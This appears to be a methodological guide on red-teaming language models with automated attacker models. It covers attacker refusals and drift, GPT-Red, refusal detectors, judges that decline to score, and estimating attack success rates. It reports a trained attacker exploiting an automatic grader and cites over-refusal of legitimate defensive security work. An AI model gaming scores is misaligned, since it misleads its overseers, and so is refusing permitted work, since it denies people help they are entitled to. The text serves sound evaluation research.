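| Attacker's score | Defender at 0.40 | Defender at 0.80 | Defender at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 31% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 0.62 | 68% | 9% | 2% |
| 0.80 | 91% | 31% | 10% |

The strongest attacker in the experiment scored about 0.62, so the last row is an extrapolation. But the table shows why an attacker that never refuses can still be useless. The weakest attacker would usually succeed on at most one of 50 objectives against either the defender at 0.80 or the one at 0.90, so a tester would conclude that both are safe. Testing with the attacker at 0.80 would reveal a 21-point difference between them.

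A capable attacker can therefore refuse some objectives and still outscore a weaker attacker that refuses none. If the attacker at 0.80 refused 30 percent of the objectives, and these were no easier or harder than the others, it would still reach 22 percent against the defender at 0.80, compared with 9 percent for the attacker at 0.62 with no refusals. The stronger attacker could refuse about 70 percent of the objectives before its score fell below the weaker one's. However, the tester would learn nothing about the objectives it refused, and might use another attacker for those.

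The capability gap was a poor predictor for four early Llama models (the three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3), which were far harder to break than their exam scores implied. The researchers left them out when calculating the median values, and suspect that unusually heavy safety training made them resistant. Llama 2 is known for refusing even some harmless requests, and the small Llama 3 seems to have been trained against attacks. Later Llama models followed the general trend. A tester therefore can't use the formula in place of a test, because it can be wrong for a defender with unusual safety training.

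Exam scores are also an imperfect guide to how well a model attacks. In Nogueira and colleagues' test, the Qwen3.5 models with 4, 35 and 397 billion parameters did about equally well against the largest of them, obtaining essays in 27, 27 and 28 percent of conversations. Refusals don't explain this, since the three were still nearly level on the three topics where they almost always made the request. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) even found a smaller model doing better in a case study on faithfulness. Phi-3.5-mini succeeded in 13.0 percent of attacks on Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 7.3 percent for Qwen2-72B and 2.9 percent for Llama-3.1-70B itself. Panfilov and colleagues found that success correlated more strongly with exam results in subjects such as psychology than with those in the natural sciences, so skill at persuasion may be part of what makes a good attacker.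 General capability is still useful for ruling out attackers that are far behind the defender, but not for choosing the best of the rest.

An attacker model can be too strong for the judge. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), the scores were noticeably worse at separating safe defenders from deliberately weakened ones in only one setup, which paired a large attacker with a smaller judge.

### Models trained for red-teaming

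A model trained specifically to attack can be stronger than its exam scores suggest, and Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may miss this. The current example is GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026. OpenAI trained it from GPT-5.5 by having it compete repeatedly against defender models that were also learning. It received a reward only for valid attacks that worked, so refusing would have earned it no reward.

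*GPT-Red* compares its attacker model with human testers and with GPT-5.5, using scenarios from a public red-teaming competition. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it had to write its attack without testing it, and did much better when it could practise on the defender. GPT-Red outperformed both the humans and GPT-5.5. On ten further tasks that involved stealing data, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy ones but stalled on the harder ones, where GPT-Red continued to make progress. An ordinary capable model may be good enough to find a defender's obvious weaknesses, but its failure on hard objectives is weak evidence that they are out of reach.

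GPT-Red doesn't solve the problem for most testers. OpenAI describes its red-teaming models as internal-only. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company also concentrated on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the defender will read, such as a web page or email. According to the paper, GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks and on getting models to produce forbidden content, which are the main concerns in conversational red-teaming.

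Scores from a trained attacker also need careful interpretation, because the target may have been trained on that attacker's attacks. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red then succeeded against it less than 4 percent of the time in the competition's scenarios. This is a real improvement, but a different attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red never explored. OpenAI also held some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks and whole types of task out of training, and between 11 percent and just under half of those attacks still worked. When it replayed attacks written by humans, none succeeded.

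A trained attacker may also learn to exploit the scoring instead of defeating the defender. In one example from the paper, the defender had to avoid symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The automatic grader counted the reply as a violation. The paper calls such ambiguous cases a common trick of its attackers. A person should therefore read a sample of the successes before anyone relies on the success rate.

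Other groups can train their own attackers. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that its trained attackers succeeded more often than the untrained Qwen3-8B on objectives outside their training, even under a different scoring method. But Qwen3-8B is a small model, which makes it a weak baseline. Some training runs that included a reward for variety collapsed and produced very poor attackers. A trained attacker needs the same checks as any other candidate.

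### Refusals that gather in particular subjects

An attacker model's overall refusal rate can be misleading. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests that students made to language models during a network defense competition. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2 percent of them, counting answers too vague to be useful as refusals.

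| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The models came from 2024 and were answering single requests from ordinary users, so these rates don't apply to attacker models in 2026. But attacker models have the same kind of safety training, and their refusals are likely to be just as uneven. Stating a good purpose may not reduce refusals. Campbell and colleagues found that the models refused 21.8 percent of requests that mentioned authorisation, such as membership of the defending team, and 11.6 percent of those that didn't.

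Qwen3.5-397B shows the same pattern in an actual attacker. Its 73 percent overall averages 100 percent on creationism, flat earth and climate denial, 90 percent on vaccines, 43 percent on race and intelligence, and zero on the Holocaust. A tester who saw only the average might accept the model and then report that defenders resist Holocaust denial almost perfectly, but the conversations with Qwen as the attacker would be almost no evidence for that. Better evidence comes from Grok and Opus, which made the request on turn 1 in about 55 conversations and never obtained an essay.

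On race and intelligence, Qwen asked for the essay in only 13 of 30 conversations but obtained seven essays, more than Opus (four) or Grok (none). If all seven came from those 13 conversations, Qwen succeeded in more than half of its attempts. Its raw score of 23 percent doesn't separate refusals from failed attempts.

### A pilot before the main run

The tester can find such gaps with a small trial run. The trial should use the same instructions, stopping rule and number of turns as the main test, and include every objective and defender. Shorter conversations would have missed most of the refusals that Sheoran and Hao recorded. A trial against a single defender could miss refusals that depend on how the defender replies.

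The tester records whether each attacker message was a real attack, a refusal or some other failure, such as a message cut off halfway or one in which the attacker answers the request itself. The record should continue after an early refusal. None of the 29 opening messages from Qwen3.5-397B that the classifier labelled contained a request for Holocaust denial, yet one of the model's conversations produced an essay, so the attacker may have resumed the attack later.

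The tester then counts refusals separately for each objective and defender. Here is an invented pilot with four objectives, two defenders and 20 conversations for each combination. The figures give the number of conversations in which the attacker refused at least once:

| Objective | Defender A | Defender B |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Malicious code | 3 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
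| Private data | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Fake research | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

Although many testers would accept the overall refusal rate of 12.5 percent (20 of 160 conversations), 14 of the 20 refusals came from a single combination, so in the main test defender B would probably look better at resisting requests for malicious code than it is. For that objective, the tester could use another attacker against both defenders, which keeps the comparison equal, or drop the objective and say so. If the test is about the opportunist, the tester can keep the attacker and report the table as part of the result.

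Testers should also report objectives they removed before the attacker model ran. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to run automated audits of other models. It discloses that 32 of 181 prepared instructions were removed beforehand, some because they triggered content filters. If a tester doesn't disclose such removals, the attacker's refusal rate looks lower than it should, because the objectives most likely to cause a refusal were never counted.

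A small pilot can find large problems but can't rule out smaller ones. If the attacker gets through ten conversations without refusing, it could still refuse in as many as 26 percent of conversations, at 95 percent confidence. After 30 conversations without a refusal, that upper limit falls to about 10 percent, and after 60 to about 5 percent. To save money, a tester can run a few conversations for every combination and add more where a refusal occurs or where the comparison matters most.

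The pilot should also check that the attacker is strong enough to test a strong defender, by trying it on one that a good attacker is known to break some of the time. Success against an easy defender shows only that the software works and that the attacker can follow its instructions. When Nogueira and colleagues used the old Qwen2.5-7B as the defender, the equally old attacker obtained essays 78 percent of the time and Opus 95 percent. Against Qwen3.5-397B, the rates were 10 and 40 percent.

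After the pilot, the tester commits to the attacker model, its exact version and the list of objectives, and excludes the pilot conversations from the final score. If the pilot compared several attackers, the winner may have led partly by luck, and including those conversations would make it look more effective than it is.

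## Detecting refusals and deciding what happens next

A pilot gives the tester a rough estimate of how many refusals to expect. In the main run, the software has to detect each one before it sends anything to the defender.

Suppose the attacker in the phishing test apologises on turn 3 for not helping with a phishing email, and the software doesn't detect the refusal. The customer-service assistant receives the apology as a customer message and replies politely, and the software counts turn 3 as an attack that the assistant resisted.

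The apology also affects later turns because it stays in the conversation. Its mention of phishing may make the defender more cautious about the next real attack, and the defender's friendly reply may lead the attacker to answer in the same tone. If the attacker never returns to its objective, the log shows ten messages and ten harmless replies, although only two of the messages were real attacks. This is harder to notice than a conversation that ends at turn 3, because the log is the expected length.

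### Five checks, in order

The software can run four checks on every attacker message, starting with the cheapest, and a person then reviews a sample.

The software first checks the stop reason, a code the model's provider returns with each reply to indicate why the text ended. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* used several of these codes. Google's service can report that a safety filter stopped Gemini's reply or blocked the request, and OpenAI's can report a content filter or return the refusal in a separate field. Anthropic's has a stop reason named "refusal". Such a code is strong evidence of a refusal or a block. But a model that refuses in ordinary prose usually finishes its text normally, so its stop reason is the same as when it writes an attack.

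Next, the software checks for technical failures. An overloaded server returns an error instead of a message, a lost connection may return nothing, and a message that reaches the length limit breaks off mid-sentence. The software should log each kind of failure separately. This check does not assess the content of complete messages, and if the provider blocks a message and returns only a blank reply, the software can log the block as a technical failure.

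The third check classifies the attacker's text, using either a list of phrases such as "I cannot" or another language model. A phrase list is fast and always gives the same answer, but it misses refusals in unexpected wording and can wrongly flag an attack that quotes the defender's last refusal. A language model can usually tell a quotation from a refusal, but it costs more to run and may itself refuse to classify the message.

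In the fourth check, a model reads the objective, the conversation so far and the new message, and judges whether the message still pursues the objective. This can catch the role confusion seen in Qwen3 235B and soft refusals, in which the attacker writes something harmless without saying that it declines. It can also wrongly reject a real attack, because many multi-turn attacks start with harmless questions. The software should therefore send a doubtful message but mark it, so that the tester can classify it after seeing the rest of the conversation.

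Finally, a person reads a sample of the messages, including some that passed every automatic check. This can reveal kinds of failure that nobody anticipated, though a small sample will probably miss the rare ones.

| What happened | What the log contains | Check most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | A refusal code, or a statement that the attacker won't continue | Stop reason or text classifier |
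| Soft refusal | A harmless message or a request for clarification | Objective check |
| Attacker drift | Messages that gradually lose sight of the objective | Objective check over several turns |
| Early declaration of completion | A claim that the task is finished | Comparison with the judge's score |
| Provider failure | An error, an empty reply or a broken-off message | Error check |

### A refusal rate that came from an overloaded server

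The order of the checks matters because a technical failure can look like a refusal. Galip Erdem confused the two in the first draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, and the version published in May 2026 explains how it happened.

Erdem had four models attack the same deliberately insecure computer, 100 times each. The attack followed a loop similar to that used in red-teaming a language model, although the target was not one. The model proposed a command, the software ran it, and the model read the output before proposing another, for up to 25 steps. The computer had three weaknesses: a web shop that accepted database commands through its search function (SQL injection), an easily guessed password, and a file server that let anyone in. A run counted as a full success if the attacker exploited all three. The instructions described the work as an authorised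 security assessment.

The software logged a refusal if a provider's filter blocked the reply, the model labelled its own reply as refused, or Anthropic's servers returned any error other than a rate limit. After a refusal on either of the first two steps, the software reminded the model that the work was authorised and asked again. From the third step on, a refusal ended the run.

The draft reported a refusal rate of 42 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Erdem went back to the logs and found that all 91 supposed refusals, spread over 42 runs, contained the same message that Anthropic's servers were overloaded. A search of the logs found no refusals by Claude itself.

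The errors affected 8 percent of the 1,135 calls to Claude, but they cut short 39 of the 100 runs. They came in clusters. After one error, the next call in the run also failed 88 percent of the time. An overload at the start of a run therefore often lasted through both repeat requests, and the software then ended the run at the third step.

The response times could have revealed the problem earlier. The errors arrived after half a second on average, while Claude's real replies took between 2.2 and 5 seconds. In one run, Claude carried out four attack steps before the error appeared on the fifth, although the instructions hadn't changed. Other developers reported the same fault at the time. The share of runs with a successful SQL injection also fell from 84 percent in the first 50 runs to 54 percent in the last 50. Someone who trusted the refusal count could have read this drop as Claude becoming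 more cautious.

| Attacker | Full success | Ended by server errors | Declared completion too early | Gave up within three steps | Reached the step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 0 | 21 | 0 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 25 | 0 | 52 | 20 | 3 |

Claude comes second in this table, but server errors caused all its failures. It succeeded fully in all 58 runs without an error and in three runs that had one. If the servers had worked, Claude might well have been the most effective of the four attackers.

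The software could also have made the opposite mistake. It deleted and repeated any run in which it couldn't read the label on any step, on the assumption that the provider had failed completely. A refusal in ordinary prose carries no such label, so the software could have deleted a run in which the model refused from start to finish. Erdem searched the logs that remained, so the finding of no refusals in 400 runs applies only to the runs that the software kept.

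Qwen2.5-Coder and GPT-4o-mini often failed in another way, by announcing that the attack was complete when it wasn't. Qwen did this in 52 cases, after exploiting one or two of the three weaknesses in 51 of them and none in the other. These announcements contained no refusal, and the software ended the run without checking the claim. In conversational red-teaming, the judge's verdict should decide whether the attack has succeeded. If the attacker announces completion but the judge's verdict is that the attack hasn't succeeded, the tester can log an early completion and apply a rule chosen in advance, such as asking the attacker to continue. Early completion needs its own category because the cause may be a misreading of the task rather than reluctance to attack.

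### When the attacker drifts

Drift sets in gradually, unlike a refusal, which happens on a particular turn. Owiredu-Ashley observed it in preliminary runs for *ADVERSA*, which lasted up to 30 turns. After about 15 turns, the attacker began to stray from its objective and adopt the defender's helpful tone. Between turns 20 and 30, it was writing messages with no adversarial content, such as "Thank you for your thoughtful insights".

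The attacker was trained only on single attack messages. In a long conversation, a growing share of the text it reads comes from the defender, which is polite even when it refuses. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that this makes the attacker's writing more polite too. For the main test, Owiredu-Ashley lowered the turn limit to ten and told the attacker not to compliment the defender or copy its tone. The paper describes this drift but does not report how often it happened, so it is unclear how much either change helped.

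If an attacker drifts from turn 15 of a 30-turn conversation, half of the defender's harmless replies are answers to harmless messages. A refusal classifier would flag none of those messages. The objective check can detect drift if it is applied to several turns together, since a single polite message doesn't prove that the attacker has given up.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* used a score of this kind, called seed adherence. A judge model reads the attacker's original instructions and the full transcript, then rates from 1 to 10 how faithfully the attacker carried them out. The defender's behaviour doesn't affect the rating, so an attacker that makes a serious attempt can score highly even if the defender refuses everything. The paper converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

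In one experiment, the attacker had 235 turns and could go back to an earlier point and try a different approach. Its first attempts averaged 0.85 to 0.88, depending on the defender. Third attempts averaged 0.55 to 0.71, and from the fourth on, scores levelled off at around 0.43 to 0.52. The researchers think that many later attempts were incomplete, and that the attacker had in effect done its job and started to experiment. Giving the attacker more turns therefore doesn't guarantee a matching increase in exposure.

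Drift can also come from the testing software. In the same paper, an added step used feedback from a copy of the defender to revise the attacker's messages so that they looked more like real use. When GPT-5.5 was the defender, adherence fell from 0.88 to 0.73. In a few of the revised conversations, the attacker spent all its turns on routine work and never reached the behaviour it was meant to test. These were among the conversations in which GPT-5.5's score for concerning behaviour improved most, but it improved because the behaviour was not tested.

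The researchers had no human ratings of adherence to compare the adherence score with. They chose their judge models by agreement with one person's ratings of 65 transcripts on a different question, whether the defender had noticed it was being tested. Opus 5 had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the human ratings when it answered that question alone, and 0.76 when it scored some 40 qualities at once. GPT-5.4 reached only 0.25 even with the single question. A tester should therefore compare the model that performs the objective check with human labels before relying on it.

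### Comparing a detector with human labels

To measure a refusal detector's reliability, people label a sample of attacker messages as refusals or not, without seeing the detector's output. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are refusals, and recall is the share of refusals that the detector flags. Low precision makes the attacker seem to refuse more often than it does. When recall is low, missed refusals are counted as attacks, so the defender seems to have faced more attacks than it did.

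At least two people should label some of the same messages, because refusals can be ambiguous. Their raw agreement can be misleading when refusals are rare. Suppose each labels 5 of 100 messages as refusals, but they agree on only two of those. They still agree on 94 percent of messages, mostly because both labelled nearly everything as an attack. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

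Chance agreement here is 90.5 percent, so kappa is only 0.37, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no more than chance. With agreement that low, the labellers should clarify their definition of a refusal before they use it to grade a detector.

Simple word lists can closely match human judgments of what counts as a refusal. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, used 13 phrases to find refusals when models completed short text fragments. Two reviewers checked 504 responses and found that the list had 100 percent precision and 98.5 percent average recall. The reviewers' kappa was 0.996.

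However, the researchers had built the list from 250 examples of the same task. Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals it found were open. In the other 97.8 percent, the model avoided the task, for instance by asking for the full prompt. A list of standard refusals would have missed almost all of these, and this list might miss just as many in a red-teaming conversation.

The recall figure also depends on how the researchers drew their sample. Only Gemma 3 triggered the list, on 13 percent of its responses, but flagged responses made up half of the Gemma sample. One reviewer found two missed refusals and the other found three. If these came from the 168 unflagged Gemma responses in the sample, the same rate across all 11,463 unflagged Gemma responses would give about 140 to 200 missed refusals. Recall would then be roughly 90 to 93 percent, which is still good but means roughly five to eight times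 as many missed refusals as a recall of 98.5 percent would mean. A tester can sample flagged and unflagged messages separately, as Haq and Saldías did, but should then weight each group by its share of all responses.

*Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) shows that a refusal detector's errors can be spread unevenly across models. Its filter flagged 67 responses in one set, and 63 were refusals, for a precision of 94 percent. All 63 came from Llama 3.1. Gemma 3 and Mistral each had one flagged response, and both were false alarms. If a comparison of attackers relied on this filter, the overall precision would hide the fact that every flag for two of the three models was wrong.

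All four false alarms contained the telltale phrase in the middle of a long, substantive answer, whereas every response that opened with such a phrase was a refusal. Counting only opening phrases would have removed the false alarms but missed nine real refusals. Once the filter treated different apostrophe characters alike, it flagged one more response, which was also a false alarm.

The absence of a refusal phrase is also weak evidence that the attacker model wrote an attack. Text without a refusal can be a joke, a vague answer or, from an attacker, polite conversation. Wan and colleagues found a similar problem on the defender's side, where 14 of the 76 papers they reviewed used refusal phrases to decide whether an attack had succeeded. In their test of 1,040 replies, a word list counted 27 attacks as successful that their human annotator did not, and missed 7 of the 48 that the annotator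 counted.

### How detection errors change the refusal rate

Let r be the attacker's true refusal rate, R the detector's recall and F the share of real attacks that it wrongly flags. The share of messages it flags is then

f = R × r + F × (1 − r)

Suppose the detector catches 90 percent of refusals and wrongly flags 5 percent of real attacks:

| True refusal rate | Share flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
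| 5% | 9.3% | 49% |
| 20% | 22.0% | 82% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 95% |

The same detector nearly doubles a low refusal rate and slightly understates a high one. Its precision also changes with the refusal rate, so a precision figure from one attacker doesn't carry over to another. Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

r = (f − F) / (R − F)

If the detector flags 22 percent of messages, the estimate is (0.22 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 20 percent. This works only if R and F are the same in the test as in the labelled sample. They may differ between defenders, since an attacker might refuse one defender openly and drift into small talk with another. The labelled sample should therefore include messages from conversations with every defender.

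The correction can fix the measured refusal rate, but it can't change what happened in the conversations. If the software holds back every flagged message, the defender never receives the real attacks that were flagged by mistake. With a true refusal rate of 20 percent, ten planned turns contain eight real attacks on average. The detector holds back 0.4 of them and lets 0.2 refusals through, so the logged exposure is 7.8 when the true figure is 7.6. A tester can limit these errors by holding back only clear refusals during the run and using a broader detector on the saved logs afterwards.

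### Judges refuse too

A safety-trained judge may also decline to score a transcript. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (September 2026), Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of 893 transcripts, or 14 percent, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined 9. Opus 5's refusals came from 33 of the attacker's instructions, mostly about cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

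Missing scores can lower the measured ASR even when attacks succeed. Suppose attacks succeed in 10 of 20 conversations about weapons and 8 of 80 about other subjects, so the true ASR is 18 percent. If the judge declines to score all 20 conversations about weapons and the software counts them as harmless, the measured ASR is 8 percent. Dropping them gives 10 percent, which is correct for the other subjects but leaves out the attacks about weapons.

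*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a paper about a small Brazilian Portuguese model, describes how easily a judge's refusals can go unnoticed. A Claude judge refused to score two of the six safety questions in a benchmark, whatever the model under test had answered, and the software averaged the other four without warning. The paper recommends reporting the judge's refusal rate for each question alongside the average score.

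The September study handled refusals in two ways. If a judge declined a transcript under one of the methods being compared, the study removed that judge's scores for the same instruction and defender under every method. This kept the comparison fair, though the removed instructions no longer counted towards the result. The study also averaged the scores of two judges and used one judge's score alone if the other declined. That saves data but can shift the scores if one judge is stricter. On the question about noticing the test, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores averaged 0.72 points below the human ratings on a scale of 1 to 10, while Opus 5's averaged 0.15 below.

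### Choosing a rule for refused turns

Once the software has detected an attacker refusal, it can ask the attacker again, skip the turn, end the conversation or hand it over to another attacker. Each choice produces a different exposure and gives the ASR a different meaning. The table assumes a plan of ten turns:

| Rule | Effect on exposure | What the ASR estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | No loss if the retry produces an attack | Success within ten real attacks, by an attacker that the tester may ask more than once |
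| Skip the turn | Loses one attack | Success within ten scheduled turns, refusals included |
| End the conversation | Loses all remaining attacks | Success before the attacker gives up |
| Hand over | No loss if the second attacker continues | Success by this pair of attackers |

A retry can recover much of the lost exposure. If the earlier defender fails against 10 percent of real attacks and the attacker refuses 30 percent of requests, skipping the refused turns gives an expected ASR of 51.6 percent. If refusals are independent, one retry per turn lowers the share of turns lost to refusal to 9 percent and raises the expected ASR to 61.5 percent, close to the 65.1 percent for an attacker that never refuses. The real gain is probably smaller, because an attacker that has just refused is likely to refuse the same request again. The second message may also be a weaker attack than the tester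 asked for, which would make the test easier even though the exposure looks complete.

After a refusal, the tester can repeat the request unchanged or revise it. Revising it changes the attacker's instructions, so the attack success rate then describes a different attacker. The tester should therefore write the revised request before the run and report that it was available. The log should keep the original refusal even if the retry succeeds. Otherwise an attacker that needed two requests for every message would appear never to have refused.

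After a server error, the software can wait and send the same request again without changing the estimand, because the error has nothing to do with the attacker's willingness. In Erdem's study, the software instead sent a reminder about authorisation when the server was overloaded. If the fault lasts, the tester can repeat the whole conversation, as long as the same rule applies to every defender and doesn't depend on how the conversation was going.

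Owiredu-Ashley's rule of skipping a refused turn is almost the same as a retry. The defender receives nothing, so the attacker gets another chance to continue the same conversation on the next turn, but the skipped turn uses up one of the ten turns. The two rules can estimate different things even when the messages up to that point are identical. With either rule, the tester must also decide whether the attacker sees its own refusal when it tries again, since seeing it might make a second refusal more likely.

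Ending the conversation at a refusal suits a test that simulates an opportunist who gives up when the chatbot refuses. In a test that simulates a determined fraudster, it discards attacks and makes any detection error more damaging. In the 400-run study, which stopped a run at any refusal from the third step on, a fault in 8 percent of calls led to the loss of 39 percent of runs. Owiredu-Ashley's software stopped only after two refusals in a row, and all four of Gemini's unsuccessful conversations still reached turn ten. Stopping at the first refusal would have shortened at least the conversation that contained two.

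If another model takes over when the attacker refuses, each defender still faces the full number of attacks, but the defenders may face different mixtures of attackers. Suppose two defenders are equally vulnerable, and attacks by the main attacker succeed 10 percent of the time and attacks by its replacement 4 percent. If the main attacker never refuses against defender A but refuses half its turns against defender B, the average success rate per turn against B is 7 percent. Over ten turns, the chance of at least one successful attack is 65.1 percent against A and 51.6 percent against B, although both faced ten real attacks. The replacement also has to continue a conversation it didn't start, which may make its attacks less coherent. Testing both defenders against each attacker separately avoids these problems but takes more runs.

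The tester has to choose a rule before the run and apply it identically to every defender. If the tester notices halfway through that one defender has received few attacks and allows extra retries only for that defender, its ASR will probably rise. The tester then can't tell how much of the change comes from the defender rather than the new rule. The written plan should give the maximum number of retries, whether a retry uses up a turn, when a conversation ends, and what happens after a server error, an early completion or a refusal by the judge.

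Exposure can differ between defenders even under the same rule, so the tester has to log every refusal and every lost turn for later analysis. If the rule proves faulty during the run, the tester should correct it and repeat the conversations with all the defenders, including those whose results looked normal.

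## Estimating attack success when conversations are cut short

The log shows which conversations the attacker cut short, but the tester has to decide how to count them. The same log can give an attack success rate (ASR) of 22, 27 or 33 percent depending on that decision.

Suppose a tester plans 100 conversations of up to three turns against one defender. A conversation ends when an attack succeeds or when the attacker refuses to write the next message.

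| Turn | Conversations under attack | Successes | Attacker refuses to go on | Conversations that continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| 2 | 70 | 7 | 14 | 49 |
| 3 | 49 | 5 | – | – |

In total, 22 conversations ended in success, 44 went through all three attacks without success, and 34 stopped early because the attacker refused. The tester wants to estimate the chance that this attacker succeeds within three real attack turns.

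### Four answers from one log

Counting the 34 refused conversations as resistance gives a success rate of 22 out of 100. This correctly estimates success within three real attacks only if none of the 34 would have succeeded later. Twenty of them had two attacks left and 14 had one. The figure is right for the opportunist who gives up when the chatbot refuses. Medical researchers sometimes make the same choice. *Survival Analysis Part IV* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) describes a review of nicotine replacement trials that counted everyone who dropped out as still smoking.

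Dropping the 34 conversations leaves 22 successes out of 66, or 33.3 percent. This estimate is too high even if the attacker refuses at random. A conversation that succeeds on turn 1 ends there, so the attacker can no longer refuse in it, and every conversation the tester drops already contains one or two failed attacks. *How to handle mortality when investigating length of hospital stay* finds the same flaw in studies that leave out patients who later died. In those studies, whether a patient is counted on the first day depends on what happens afterwards.

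A life table uses each conversation for as long as it lasted. For every turn, the tester calculates the share of attacked conversations that resisted, then multiplies the shares. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, give the general rule, known as the Kaplan–Meier estimate. If n conversations come under attack on turn t and d of them end in success, the chance of resisting all attacks up to that turn is

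S(t) = S(t − 1) × (1 − d/n), starting from S(0) = 1

In the example, this is 90/100 × 63/70 × 44/49, or 72.7 percent, so the estimated ASR is 27.3 percent. In effect, the life table assigns the lost turns the success rates of the conversations that continued. Each of the 20 conversations refused after turn 1 gets a 19.2 percent chance of a later success, which adds 3.8 successes. Each of the 14 refused after turn 2 gets a 10.2 percent chance, which adds 1.4. The method is valid only if the refused conversations would have had the same chance of success as those that continued.

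The tester can also assume nothing about the refused conversations. At worst for the defender, all 34 would have ended in success, for a total of 56. At best, none would have, so the ASR lies between 22 and 56 percent. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives such bounds by splitting the data into an observed part and a missing part. If u is the unknown share of the 34 that would have succeeded, then

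ASR = 0.22 + 0.34 × u

The width of the bounds, 34 points, is the share of conversations with a missing outcome. All four answers come from this formula with different values of u:

| Treatment of the refused conversations | Assumed share that would have succeeded | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Count as resistance | 0% | 22% |
| Life table | 15.5% | 27.3% |
| Drop | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Assume nothing | 0 to 100% | 22 to 56% |

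Researchers disagree about whether bounds this wide are useful. Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case approach in 1954 but later decided that the values it gave were too large to be useful. Manski replies that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible, and that a researcher with wide bounds should accept that the data can't support a stronger conclusion. Even the wide bounds here rule out some claims, such as that the defender resists 80 percent of these attacks. Bounds can also be wide after very few refusals if the test is small, as with Owiredu-Ashley's range of one to three objectives out of five for Gemini.

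### When refusals are related to success

The life table fails if the attacker tends to refuse in conversations that were either more or less likely to succeed than the rest. Statisticians call this informative censoring. In a clinical trial, it may happen when patients drop out because they are getting worse. It is a particular danger in red-teaming because the attacker continues or refuses based on the conversation so far.

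The life table can give an ASR that is too low or too high. An attacker may withdraw when the defender starts to give harmful details, as DeepSeek-R1 did after its successes. If it withdraws just before the conversation reaches the judge's threshold, the conversations it cut short were the ones most likely to succeed, and the estimate is too low. But an attacker may also refuse the most extreme objectives, which the defender would have refused too, as may have happened with Qwen3.5-397B and Holocaust denial. In that case the estimate is too high.

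The totals can't show which of these happened. Below are two invented ways in which the same 100 conversations could divide between objectives about weapons and objectives about fraud. Each cell gives the conversations under attack, the successes and the refusals:

| Objectives | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Life table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Log A:** weapons | 50, 0, 20 | 30, 0, 14 | 16, 0, – | 0% |
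| **Log A:** fraud | 50, 10, 0 | 40, 7, 0 | 33, 5, – | 44.0% |
| **Log B:** weapons | 40, 0, 0 | 40, 0, 0 | 40, 0, – | 0% |
| **Log B:** fraud | 60, 10, 20 | 30, 7, 14 | 9, 5, – | 71.6% |

Both logs add up to the original table, and a life table for all 100 conversations gives 27.3 percent for either log. If the tester instead makes a separate life table for each kind of objective and averages the results, weighted by the number of planned conversations, the estimate is 22 percent for log A and 43 percent for log B. The estimates differ because the refusals in log A all came on objectives where the attacks never worked, while those in log B all came on objectives where they often did.

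Separate life tables solve the problem if refusals are unrelated to success within each kind of objective. When several features matter, such as the objective and the score of the defender's last reply, the groups soon become too small. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* (Barenbrug, Godding and colleagues, 2026) recommends weighting as one alternative. The analyst estimates how likely each case was to remain in the study and gives more weight to those that were likely to drop out but didn't.

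For the fraud objectives in log B, for example, 50 conversations had resisted after turn 1 and the attacker continued 30 of them, so each of the 30 counts as 1.67 to represent the other 20 as well. After turn 2, the attacker continued 9 out of 23, which raises the weight to 4.26. The five successes on turn 3 therefore count as 21, or about half of the 43 successes in the estimate. One more or one fewer success on that turn would change the ASR by more than four points. Barenbrug and colleagues advise checking for extreme weights for this reason, and warn that weighting can't correct for anything the researchers didn't measure.

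*Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (Zeng, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that combines weights with a model that predicts the missing outcomes, and applies it to conversations that users didn't rate. The estimate is sound if either the weights or the predictions are correct. However, both rely on the recorded features to explain why data are missing, so both can be wrong if an attacker refuses because of something the log doesn't capture.

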